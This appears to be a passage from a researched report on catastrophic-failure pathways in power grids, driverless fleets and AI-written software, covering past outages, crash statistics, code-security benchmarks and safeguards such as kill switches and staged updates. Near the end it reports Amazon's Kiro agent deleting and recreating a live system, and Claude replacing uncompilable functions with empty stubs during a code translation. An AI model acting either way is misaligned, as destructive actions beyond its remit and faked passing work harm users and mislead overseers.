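| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | about 8.5 million Windows computers | 78 minutes | about ten days for nearly all |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | power for the whole mainland of both countries | under two minutes | about 12 hours in Portugal, 16 in Spain |

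### The alarms that failed in Ohio

On 14 August 2003 a software bug silenced the alarms in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. Its operators took the silence to mean that all was well. Over the next hour and a half, three major power lines sagged into trees that the company had failed to cut back, and each line disconnected. A monitoring tool at the regional grid organisation could have revealed the danger, but an analyst had forgotten to turn its automatic mode back on after fixing a problem.

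Shortly after 4 p.m. another line disconnected and the cascade began, reaching New York and Ontario within minutes. The grid split into separate areas, and the cascade stopped in those that had enough lines and power stations to stay stable.

Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell later estimated that about 90 more people than usual died in New York City. If they are right, this blackout was a catastrophe by the 50-death threshold. Estimates of its US cost ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion, far below $100 billion.

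The official investigators of the 2003 blackout found that disconnecting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about 2% of what the blackout eventually cut off, could have prevented the cascade. Without that load shedding, a local problem became an international one. Software that fails to disconnect customers when necessary could therefore be as dangerous as the unnecessary load shedding that Gartner worries about.

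AI might have noticed that the alarms were silent when the line readings should have set them off, although a much simpler program could have checked whether the alarms were working. AI could also make this kind of failure harder to catch, because an operator can test for alarms that have gone silent, but a faulty model may keep producing believable advice.

### One update, 8.5 million computers

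The failure of 19 July 2024 was a common-cause failure. CrowdStrike sells security software that airlines, hospitals, banks and many other organisations use. That day it sent Windows computers a new data file that made the software try to read a 21st value when it had received only 20, and the computers crashed. A bug in CrowdStrike's program for checking such files had let the error through.

The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. The crashed computers could not simply download a repair, so staff had to restart many of them by hand and delete the file. Hospitals postponed operations, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

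This is close to the flawed update Voster has in mind, except that the fault was in conventional software. If many utilities bought their demand forecasts from one AI company, a bad update could affect all of them in the same hour.

The crashes were obvious, but a model that began to underestimate demand by 5% would keep running, and operators might not notice the error until a hot evening used up their reserves. Utilities usually hold reserves for forecast errors, though, so a modest error would do much less damage than a crashed control system.

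### The Iberian blackout

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 began with high voltage. Voltage is a little like the pressure in a water pipe, and when it rises too far, equipment disconnects automatically to prevent damage. Generators can keep voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which moves back and forth in an alternating current without doing useful work.

ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from the association of European grid operators, explains why Spain had so little protection. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, close to the level at which generators disconnect, while Portugal allowed up to 420. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Some conventional power stations also did not meet the requirements. Earlier that day, operators had calmed swings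 in the grid with measures that also raised the voltage.

At 12:32:57, plants producing 355 megawatts disconnected around Granada. Nineteen seconds later, another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz, followed a second later by 928 megawatts across five provinces. Each loss made the voltage rise further, so more plants disconnected. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the Granada loss, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too.

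Automatic load shedding started but could not stop the collapse, because the problem was excess voltage. Disconnecting customers can make the excess worse, since voltage rises when less power flows through the lines. An AI system that had learned to shed load whenever the grid looked unstable might have responded in the wrong way.

The separation from France protected the rest of Europe. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* reports no significant disturbance there, apart from brief disruption in a small area of France. Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, even though the first attempts to restart some power stations without outside electricity failed, according to Digital Substation. At least seven people died from indirect consequences of the blackout, three of them from carbon monoxide produced by emergency generators, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and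 Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*.

Even a blackout of two whole countries was well below the threshold for a catastrophe. GovAI's estimate for the American grid implied a cost of about $6 per person per hour. At that rate, 57 million people without power for 16 hours would lose about $5.5 billion, and the loss would reach $100 billion after about 12 days. Deaths could pass 50 much sooner, especially in extreme heat or cold.

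ENTSO-E does not list AI among the causes, which its president called a "perfect storm", Euronews (2026) reported. Spain had large coils, called reactors, that lower the voltage, but operators had to switch them by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and there was no time to add the rest. More automation might have helped, since ordinary automatic switches could have acted faster.

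AI might have helped earlier, because the voltage had begun to vary noticeably at 10:30. But Europe had never had a blackout of this kind, so a model trained on past failures would have had no example to learn from.

### Data centres that leave the grid

Another claim is that AI could destabilise the grid through the electricity it uses, rather than the decisions it makes. A large data centre can switch to its own backup power instantly. If many do so at once, the grid suddenly has too much electricity, and its frequency and voltage rise.

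On 10 July 2024, a part failed on a power line in Virginia. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, reports in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* that automatic equipment kept trying to reconnect the line, causing six short faults in 82 seconds. Many data centres had controls that counted the resulting voltage dips and switched to backup power after three in a minute. This took about 1,500 megawatts of demand off the grid, most of it for hours.

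It happened again in February 2025. The grid operator PJM puts that loss at about 1,500 megawatts, while NERC's chief engineer gave 1,800 megawatts, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

The largest event so far was on 22 July 2026, when a cable pulled free of its fitting on another Virginia line. Data centres using 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. The voltage rose, and a second group using 1,099 megawatts also switched, so this was a small cascade. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) shows that demand in the area fell by 22% in a minute, from 17,448 to 13,579 megawatts. PJM brought the balance between supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes, and the data centres reconnected within half an hour.

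These events are useful evidence about the last step in Gartner's chain, because a data centre disconnecting without warning has much the same effect on the grid as faulty software cutting off a group of customers. The Virginia grid lost more than a fifth of its demand and did not collapse. But it is part of a huge network that could absorb the loss, which was only about 4% of the demand PJM serves. A smaller or more isolated grid might not have coped.

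The danger could grow quickly, since the 2026 loss was two and a half times as large as the 2024 loss. But it is not specific to AI, because data centres also run ordinary websites and business software, and cryptocurrency mines have caused similar problems.

NERC's alert *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) sets out seven "essential actions" for grid companies, such as studying how much demand could vanish at once. It was only the third alert NERC had issued at this level, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). Companies had to report on their progress but face no penalty for not taking the actions. In July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards by the end of the year. PJM does not expect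 the rules on staying connected through brief disturbances until 2027.

### How the safeguards can fail

**Manual fallback.** CISA and its partners want every process that uses AI to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Gartner recommends a "kill-switch" that only authorised operators can use. Either is useful only if the operators know that something is wrong and have time to act. The operators in Ohio did not know, and those in Spain did not have time. The agencies also worry, as SIPRI does, that people will lose skills.

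People may also be unable to handle as much work as the automated system they replace. In August 2023, an unusual flight plan shut down the British system that processes flight plans, and then its backup, which ran the same software. Staff entered plans by hand, but could manage only about 60 an hour instead of several hundred. The fallback kept aircraft safe, but airlines cancelled more than 1,500 flights.

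A kill switch can have a similar drawback. If AI is doing work that the grid needs every second, turning it off is safe only if something else takes over immediately. Operators therefore have a good reason to keep the older control system running alongside the new one, even though running both costs more.

**Limits on commands.** A simple program between an AI system and the switches can reject any order outside fixed bounds. This would stop the chain of events Gartner describes even if nobody had noticed the mistake. Where possible, CISA and its partners recommend a stricter limit, in which the control network sends data out to the AI system but gives it no standing access back in. Even without that access, the AI system can still mislead the person who operates the switches.

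Limits can fail when engineers set them one site at a time. Suppose an AI system at each of 50 substations is allowed to disconnect up to 100 megawatts. If all 50 run the same model and make the same error, they could disconnect 5,000 megawatts without any of them breaking its limit. The generators in Spain and the data centres in Virginia together endangered the grid in a similar way, because each protected its own equipment. Engineers therefore need to limit the total as well. But a total limit of 1,000 megawatts would have blocked the load shedding that could have saved the grid in 2003, so operators would need a way to override it in an emergency.

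**Staged updates.** A company can install an update on a few machines, wait, and continue only if those machines still work. If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to 1% of the computers that crashed, it would have disabled about 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million. Customers could already delay new versions of CrowdStrike's main program, but the company sent data files to everyone at once. AI systems have the same weakness if engineers test each new model carefully but change its settings or data without a trial.

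Waiting works best for faults that appear quickly. If an error appears only on the hottest day of the year, a one-week trial at a random time of year has about a 2% chance of including that day. Gartner therefore recommends testing changes on a digital twin, a detailed computer model of the real system, where engineers can simulate a heatwave. But they still have to think of the conditions to simulate, and few would have thought of the Iberian collapse before it happened.

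Staged updates also give attackers more time, because if a security fix takes a week to reach most machines, those machines stay exposed for that week. Operators could release urgent security fixes quickly and stage every other change, including new settings for AI models.

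## Can driverless-vehicle accidents reach the scale of a catastrophe?

A catastrophe here means a single event that kills at least 50 people, the lower of the Forecasting Research Institute's two thresholds. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists 36,560 deaths on American roads in 2018, or about 100 a day, but these happened in separate crashes. One car seldom kills more than a few people, so a driverless fleet could reach the threshold only if one cause made many cars crash, or if stopped cars kept people from escaping or getting help. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so the cars can fail together, as 8.5 million Windows computers did in July 2024.

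### How often driverless cars crash

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, publishes a detailed crash record. Waymo counts 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
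|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The human figures cover passenger vehicles of every age and all their drivers, including drunk ones, and are weighted towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. Crashes count no matter who caused them. Based on the percentages, Waymo had about 3 crashes in the most serious category, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even with so few Waymo crashes, chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that wide. A 95% range for the true reduction is roughly 85% to 99%.

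Waymo's own researchers developed the method, and some of their choices affect the result. They raised the injury-crash figure for human drivers because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, rather than 82%. They did not correct the other two figures for human drivers, which probably makes Waymo look slightly worse on those measures.

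Other evidence mostly agrees. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, by Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than among human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared only with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so modern safety equipment explains little of the gap. Understanding AI reviewed Waymo's 45 most serious crashes over several months up to mid-2025. The crash that was arguably most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off.

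*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports driverless crashes to the American government. It compares types of crash rather than crash rates, and its results are consistent with Waymo's finding that the largest safety gains are at intersections. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan said the similar results across cities strengthen the conclusions, though her comment appeared in Waymo's own announcement, *From the road* (2026).

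The main dispute is about how far these results apply. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The figures for human drivers exclude freeways, where crashes happen at higher speeds, and none of the five cities gets much snow. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard to beat, but nobody records how many miles they drive. The results are also weak evidence about other companies' cars.

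*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) warns against comparing its incident rate for driverless cars with the police-reported crash rate for all American drivers, because its incidents include near misses and software faults that no human driver would report to the police. The rates are close, at 1.67 incidents and 2.1 crashes per million miles, so this cruder comparison can make driverless cars look no safer than people.

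### Too few deaths to compare

Human drivers in the United States have caused between 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. Taking 1.2 as the rate, the 3/n rule gives the distance a fleet must drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse:

3 / (1.2 / 100,000,000) = 250 million miles

Waymo passed that distance between April and June 2026, but its vehicles had been involved in fatal crashes by then. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, was hit by another car and died.

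If those were the only two deaths, the upper bound would be 6.3 deaths in 271.3 million miles, or 2.3 per 100 million, about twice the human rate. Waymo would need to reach a total of about 525 million miles with no further deaths to bring the bound down to 1.2 per 100 million. At its current pace of about 4 million miles a week, it would get there in the second half of 2027.

This test is too strict on Waymo in one way, because it counts every fatal crash with a human driver in full against Waymo's miles alone, while the national rate counts a crash between two human drivers once against both drivers' miles. Leaving out crashes that Waymo did not cause would be fairer only if the human rate left out blameless drivers too. The test is too lenient in another way, because Waymo drives mostly in cities, while deadlier rural roads raise the national death rate.

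The injury figures make it likely that Waymo's cars also kill fewer people. Proving that they kill 80% fewer would take 1.25 billion miles without a death, and the software would change many times over that distance.

### Cars that still need a driver

Most Teslas on the road need a driver. Their software steers and brakes, but a person must watch the road and take over when it makes a mistake. Tesla accounts for most of the crash reports involving systems of this kind. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* attributes this more to the number of Teslas than to a higher risk per mile. These cars' crash rates reflect the driver and the software together, and they can't show how often the cars would crash without a driver because nobody counts all the crashes that drivers prevent.

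In October 2025 federal regulators opened an inquiry into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that some had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road. Tesla also began a small robotaxi service in Austin that year, at first with an employee in each car. In one month its cars hit trees, poles, buses and trucks, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026). Nobody can work out a crash rate from that list without the mileage.

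### What failed in Tempe and San Francisco

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would continue into the car's path.

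The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the crash. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting, because false alarms had been causing needless hard braking. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car. The car was not driverless, because its last safeguard was an operator who sat at the wheel to catch mistakes, but she was looking at her phone. She had little to do for hours, and automation bias is hard to resist in those conditions.

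On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of an empty Cruise robotaxi, which braked but also hit her. The robotaxi's software misclassified the collision as a side impact. It was programmed to pull over after a minor collision, so the car drove on for about 20 feet with the woman underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

Pulling over is usually sensible, but here it did harm because the software had misclassified what had happened and there was no driver who might have heard a scream. Cruise also failed to tell regulators clearly about the dragging. California suspended its permits, and the company eventually ceased operations, as Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) recounts.

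Neither accident came close to killing 50 people. But the faults were in software and settings shared by the other cars in each fleet, so any of those cars could have failed in the same way in the same circumstances.

### Recalls of the whole fleet

Recalls are better evidence of shared faults. When a driverless car's software has a defect, the company usually has to recall every car that runs it, though the repair may be only a download. In May 2025 Waymo recalled about 1,200 cars after some had hit gates and chains. In December it recalled its software again because cars had illegally passed stopped school buses (Jacobs, *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*). In June 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 cars, some of which had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction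 zones*).

Federal investigators also looked into the school bus incidents. According to the Italian site Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026), the NTSB found that in one case a remote operator who was there to correct the software made the same kind of mistake, telling a Waymo to drive past a bus with its lights flashing.

These recalls show that dangerous faults can get through testing and into a whole fleet. The damage was limited because each car made the mistake only when it met a school bus or a closed ramp. The errors therefore came one at a time over weeks or months, and Waymo could correct them before many people got hurt.

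### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the city, and many driverless cars faced the same problem at once. Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area.

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sent a remote operator a request to confirm that it was safe to go. The operator advises on the safest action but does not drive the car, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small.

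The requests came in faster than operators could answer them, and cars waited in the road. Waymo told a hearing in March 2026 that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). A hypothetical example shows how abruptly such a system can fail. If all 70 operators are on duty and each answers two requests a minute, they can handle 140 a minute. On a normal day, 800 cars that each ask for help once an hour produce about 13 requests a minute. If each car instead asks every four minutes, they produce 200 a minute, and the queue grows until about 240 cars are standing still. The remaining 560 then send 140 requests a minute, which the operators can handle.

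The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo's data for the state regulator shows 1,593 stoppages, each lasting at least two minutes. Waymo seems to have had only about half that many cars in the area, so many must have stopped more than once, though some accounts describe more than 1,500 stalled cars. Some cars blocked others, which made the jam harder to clear. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests that this may be difficult to fix when software treats each car as independent.

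At least three of the cars got in the way of emergency services, according to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Workers had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand.

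Waymo eventually suspended its service, told the cars to park and brought them back to their depots in groups. It says it did this while officials were urging people to stay off the streets. Mayor Daniel Lurie says he had called a Waymo chief executive and asked for the cars' immediate removal, according to Lightsource.

Waymo later sent the fleet a software update that gives cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. In the invented example, cutting requests by a third would be enough to prevent the queue. The update repairs a fault that Waymo now knows about, but an earthquake might also bring rubble, smoke and a dead phone network. The cars could then need help more often and have no way to request it.

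Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called the stoppage an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, according to Fortune (2025). This seems right, so a low crash rate would not have revealed the weakness. Since July 2026, a California law has required companies to let emergency workers reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

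### Wuhan, and stoppages that could kill

In a similar stoppage in Wuhan, China, robotaxis from the technology company Baidu's Apollo Go service began to stop in the road shortly before 9 p.m. on 31 March 2026. A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Apollo Go had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city.

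One passenger spent much of a nearly two-hour journey in a stationary car on an elevated ring road. He could have opened the doors, but heavy traffic was passing. A recorded message gave the cause as a "network issue". In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026), Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, says the cars probably lost contact with the company's computers. He says they should have been able to pull over instead of stopping in traffic.

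Police reported no injuries, although CarExpert cites a report of at least three road accidents linked to the stoppage. Authorities suspended the service in Wuhan, and China stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars nationwide. The United States had no comparable freeze after the San Francisco incident, and it still has no federal law specifically on driverless-car safety, Gioino notes.

In both cities, the cars stopped, which is what engineers often want a machine to do when it can't tell how to proceed. A stopped car is unlikely to kill anyone by itself, but hundreds of them can block a city's roads. A stoppage would have to be far worse than San Francisco's to kill 50 people by delaying ambulances. City officials described one 40-minute delay, and if a delay that long killed one patient in ten, 50 deaths would require 500 of them.

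Stalled driverless cars are more worrying in an evacuation. California's Camp Fire killed 85 people in 2018, some of them in or near their cars while trying to escape on crowded roads. A few stalled robotaxis on the only road out of a town could have trapped many more. Smith wants emergency plans to allow for lost communications, overwhelmed remote operators and many people who depend on driverless cars to escape. San Francisco's emergency and fire departments asked Waymo to add their warnings about areas to avoid to its software, but a company representative would not commit to that at the hearing.

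### One faulty update

Crashes could reach the threshold more directly. Suppose a fleet has 10,000 cars, each of which drives 50,000 miles a year. At the human rate, ordinary crashes would kill:

10,000 × 50,000 × 1.2 / 100,000,000 = 6 people a year

If a faulty update caused a fatal crash in 2% of the cars, there would be 200 crashes and at least 200 deaths, as many as the fleet would otherwise cause in 33 years. If the cars were 80% safer than human drivers in normal use, the fleet would save 4.8 lives a year, and the update would cancel out about 42 years of that benefit. A fleet could therefore have an excellent safety record for decades and still cause more deaths overall than human drivers would have.

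The 2% is an assumption, and reaching it would take many crashes, because most crashes at city speeds are not fatal. A pedestrian hit by a car has roughly a 10% chance of dying at 23 miles an hour and about a 50% chance at 42. If one crash in ten killed somebody, 2,000 of the 10,000 cars would have to crash to reach 2%.

Timing matters even more. If 200 fatal crashes came at random over a day, there would be about eight an hour. A company that noticed the first few and stopped the fleet within an hour would prevent most of the deaths, and it would take about six hours to reach 50. To kill that many people in minutes, something would have to set off the fault in many cars together. Parts of this chain have happened, but never in combination:

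| What would have to happen | Nearest recorded evidence |
|---|---|
| A dangerous fault gets through testing | observed in the school-bus and construction-zone recalls |
| Most of the fleet runs the faulty software | observed in the same recalls |
| One event affects many cars within minutes | observed in San Francisco and probably Wuhan, where the cars stopped |
| The cars keep moving and emergency braking does not prevent a crash | observed in one Uber test car |
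| Many cars crash fast enough to kill | conjecture |
| The company cannot stop the rest in time | conjecture |

The third and fourth rows are hard to combine. The events that have affected many cars at once, such as a power cut, made the software less certain, and cars stop when their software is uncertain. A mass crash requires software that is confident but wrong, for example because every car uses a map that shows a closed bridge as open. Even then, cameras and other sensors might detect the missing road.

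Releasing updates in stages would limit the damage here too. If only 1% of the fleet had received the faulty update, the expected number of fatal crashes would be two instead of 200. If a fault stays hidden until a certain date or an unusual event, a separate braking system with its own software would help more, unless someone switches it off, as Uber did.

In a fleet of 2.9 million driver-supervised cars, a fault would reach 50 deaths if it caused a fatal crash in only one car in 58,000. Drivers could brake or steer to avoid a crash in many of the other cars, but some would be looking elsewhere, and a sudden swerve at motorway speed leaves almost no time to react.

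### If someone took control of the cars

An attacker could strike at rush hour instead of relying on chance, and could also try to disable the safeguards. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely cut the power of a Jeep on a motorway while a journalist who had agreed to the test was driving. Its manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The Jeep was an ordinary car, so driverless cars are not uniquely exposed, but they have no one at the controls who can brake.

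A driverless fleet is also more centralised than a power grid. To cause $100 billion in damage through a grid, an attacker would have to coordinate intrusions at dozens to hundreds of targets. A fleet gets its software from one company, so one successful intrusion might be enough, though the company can also concentrate its defences on protecting that software.

Several things make this difficult. An attacker who took over a remote operator's account at Waymo would have limited power, because the operators advise the car and do not steer it. Cars can also reject any update that lacks the company's digital signature, a code that proves where the software came from. That protection fails if someone alters the software before the company signs it. Russian hackers did this to the American software firm SolarWinds in 2020, and thousands of its customers installed the altered version. But the hackers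 wanted to spy, and writing software that makes thousands of cars crash on different streets would be much harder than writing software that copies files.

No known attack has made a driverless fleet crash. As with the power grid, states are probably the most able to carry out a mass attack, and they would have to expect retaliation.

Some of the limits are weakening as fleets grow. Waymo had about 2,500 cars at the time of the blackout and now has more than 4,000 in 15 cities, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*. At one death per crash, 50 deaths would require fatal crashes in 1.25% of a fleet of 4,000 cars, but only 0.05% of a fleet of 100,000. Waymo is also expanding onto freeways, where a crash is more likely to kill and a stopped car is in more danger. An emergency stop for the whole fleet would therefore have to get cars off the road safely. It would also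 have to work if the company's normal connection to the cars failed.

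## Do errors in AI-written software and AI-designed products reach the public?

A faulty update is dangerous in a driverless fleet because every car receives it. Flaws in other mass-produced products spread the same way, and AI now writes software and helps design drugs, computer chips and machine parts. In this scenario, AI proposes a flawed design, the checks miss the flaw, a company sells or installs the product in large numbers, and the flaw then does harm under conditions too rare to have come up in testing.

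Catastrophe here means at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the Forecasting Research Institute's lower threshold. The total covers every copy of one flawed design, so the deaths can happen separately, as when a flawed drug kills patients one at a time.

Trials are more reliable for products that AI designed than for products that contain AI. A pill that AI designed is an ordinary chemical, and every pill from the factory is the same, so a trial of some pills is good evidence about the rest. A surgical device that contains AI produces a new output for each patient, so it may do well in a trial but badly on patients unlike those tested.

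### The Boeing 737 MAX

The later steps of this pathway occurred with the Boeing 737 MAX, without any AI. Boeing gave the aircraft larger engines, which made its nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. During development, Boeing let MCAS move the tail about four times as far as first planned, and the software could activate repeatedly. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within seconds, but their manuals did not describe MCAS.

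The Federal Aviation Administration delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees and approved the aircraft in 2017. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor led MCAS to push a Lion Air flight into the sea, killing 189 people. The agency then estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, the same fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed 157 people, bringing the total to 346. Regulators grounded the fleet of nearly 400 aircraft only after this second crash.

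Boeing's MCAS software on the 737 MAX worked as specified. The mistake was in the specification, where Boeing had relied on one sensor and expected too much of the pilots, so checking the code against the specification would not have caught it. Every plane had the flaw, but it appeared only when a sensor failed. A design produced by an AI system could pass certification with a similar flaw, perhaps more easily, since there may be no engineer who can explain why it relies on a single sensor.

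### Security flaws in AI-written code

By early 2026, AI generated about half of Google's new code, according to the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026). Code can do everything its user wanted and still let an attacker in, so researchers test function and security separately.

*BaxBench* (2025) tested language models on writing back ends, the server programs behind websites and apps. Its 392 tasks combined 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks. Attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that worked. A later test, SecureVibeBench, gave coding agents 105 tasks based on past vulnerabilities in 41 open-source projects, and the best combination of agent and model produced correct and secure code 23.8% of the time, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026).

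*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these tests, covers more languages and kinds of flaw. It uses 150 vulnerabilities in real software. The researchers removed the code around each one and asked an agent, without mentioning security, to rewrite it from a description of what it should do. They set three tasks for each vulnerability: filling in a function, writing a whole file, and rebuilding a large part of the project. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether the original attack still succeeded.

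Five of the six models produced working code on about 90% of the 450 tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on 25.1% of the tasks. A user who checked only that the program worked would usually have released code with a security flaw.

Wu and colleagues then ran four of the models again with one extra sentence asking for secure code:

| Model | Working and secure, no reminder | With reminder |
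|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

For three of the four, much of the problem was that nobody had asked them to avoid such flaws. Results also depended heavily on the kind of flaw. Without the reminder, agents across all six models avoided memory errors in 34% of attempts, because careful code includes checks for them anyway, but avoided leaking private information in fewer than 1%. To prevent leaks, an agent has to work out which data the program should withhold. The description did not include this, so, as with MCAS, the code followed a specification that left out something important. The reminder hardly helped with leaks.

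These figures do not mean that three quarters of AI-written code is insecure, because Wu and colleagues picked places where real software had contained a vulnerability, and favoured the difficult ones. The original code had failed in all 150 cases, so the benchmark cannot show whether human programmers would do better. The agents also had one attempt each and no reviewer. The rate looks lower in ordinary use. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports that a scan of 7,703 AI-attributed files in public GitHub repositories found a detectable weakness in 12.1%. But many files do nothing that an attacker could exploit, and scanners miss some flaws.

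More worryingly, for 252 of the 450 tasks, none of the six models produced a secure solution. Companies that use different AI tools could therefore still release the same flaw, and one attack could work against all of them (a common-cause failure). Fixes may not last either, since *PRECEPT* (2026) found that agents that fix a vulnerability often introduce the same type again in later sessions. But such a flaw would cause deaths only if someone exploited it, and an attacker who wanted to black out a country would still face the coordination difficulties that GovAI described.

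### An outage at Amazon

AI coding tools can also do damage without an attacker. In December 2025 a system used by customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, went down for 13 hours. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make some changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to a Financial Times report relayed by The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* says the outage mainly affected China.

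Amazon attributed the AWS outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports at least two outages involving AI tools. It also reports that the tools had an operator's permissions and that AWS began requiring a second person's review only after the outages.

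Both accounts can be true. The permissions determined how much damage the agent could do, and the agent chose to delete. A person with the same permissions could have made the same mistake, though most engineers would hesitate before deleting a system that customers were using. Amazon never published its internal report on the cause, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, so outsiders cannot judge how much the AI mattered. The outage was much smaller than the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, which was caused by a fault in conventional software.

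### Reviewing a million lines in eleven days

Amazon's remedy of a second human reviewer works only when there is little enough code for a person to read. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a project with far more code than that. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser. Anthropic, which makes Claude, now owns Bun and employs its creator, Jarred Sumner, so he has an interest in Claude's success. In May 2026 he used Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines from the language Zig into Rust, which automatically rules out many memory errors. The translation took 11 days, and he estimates that it would have taken three engineers about a year.

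The finished change added 1,009,272 lines. A common guideline for careful code review is to read at most 400 lines an hour. At that rate, one person would need about 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work, to read the change once.

Sumner relied on three other things. First, two copies of Claude reviewed each change that a third copy made. They saw only the change, not the third copy's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. Second, Bun already had automated tests that made more than a million checks on each of the main operating systems. Third, Sumner watched the process, compared much of the old and new code himself, and changed the instructions when he saw a pattern of mistakes. At one stage, when a function would not compile, Claude was replacing it with an empty one. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the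 problem stopped within hours.

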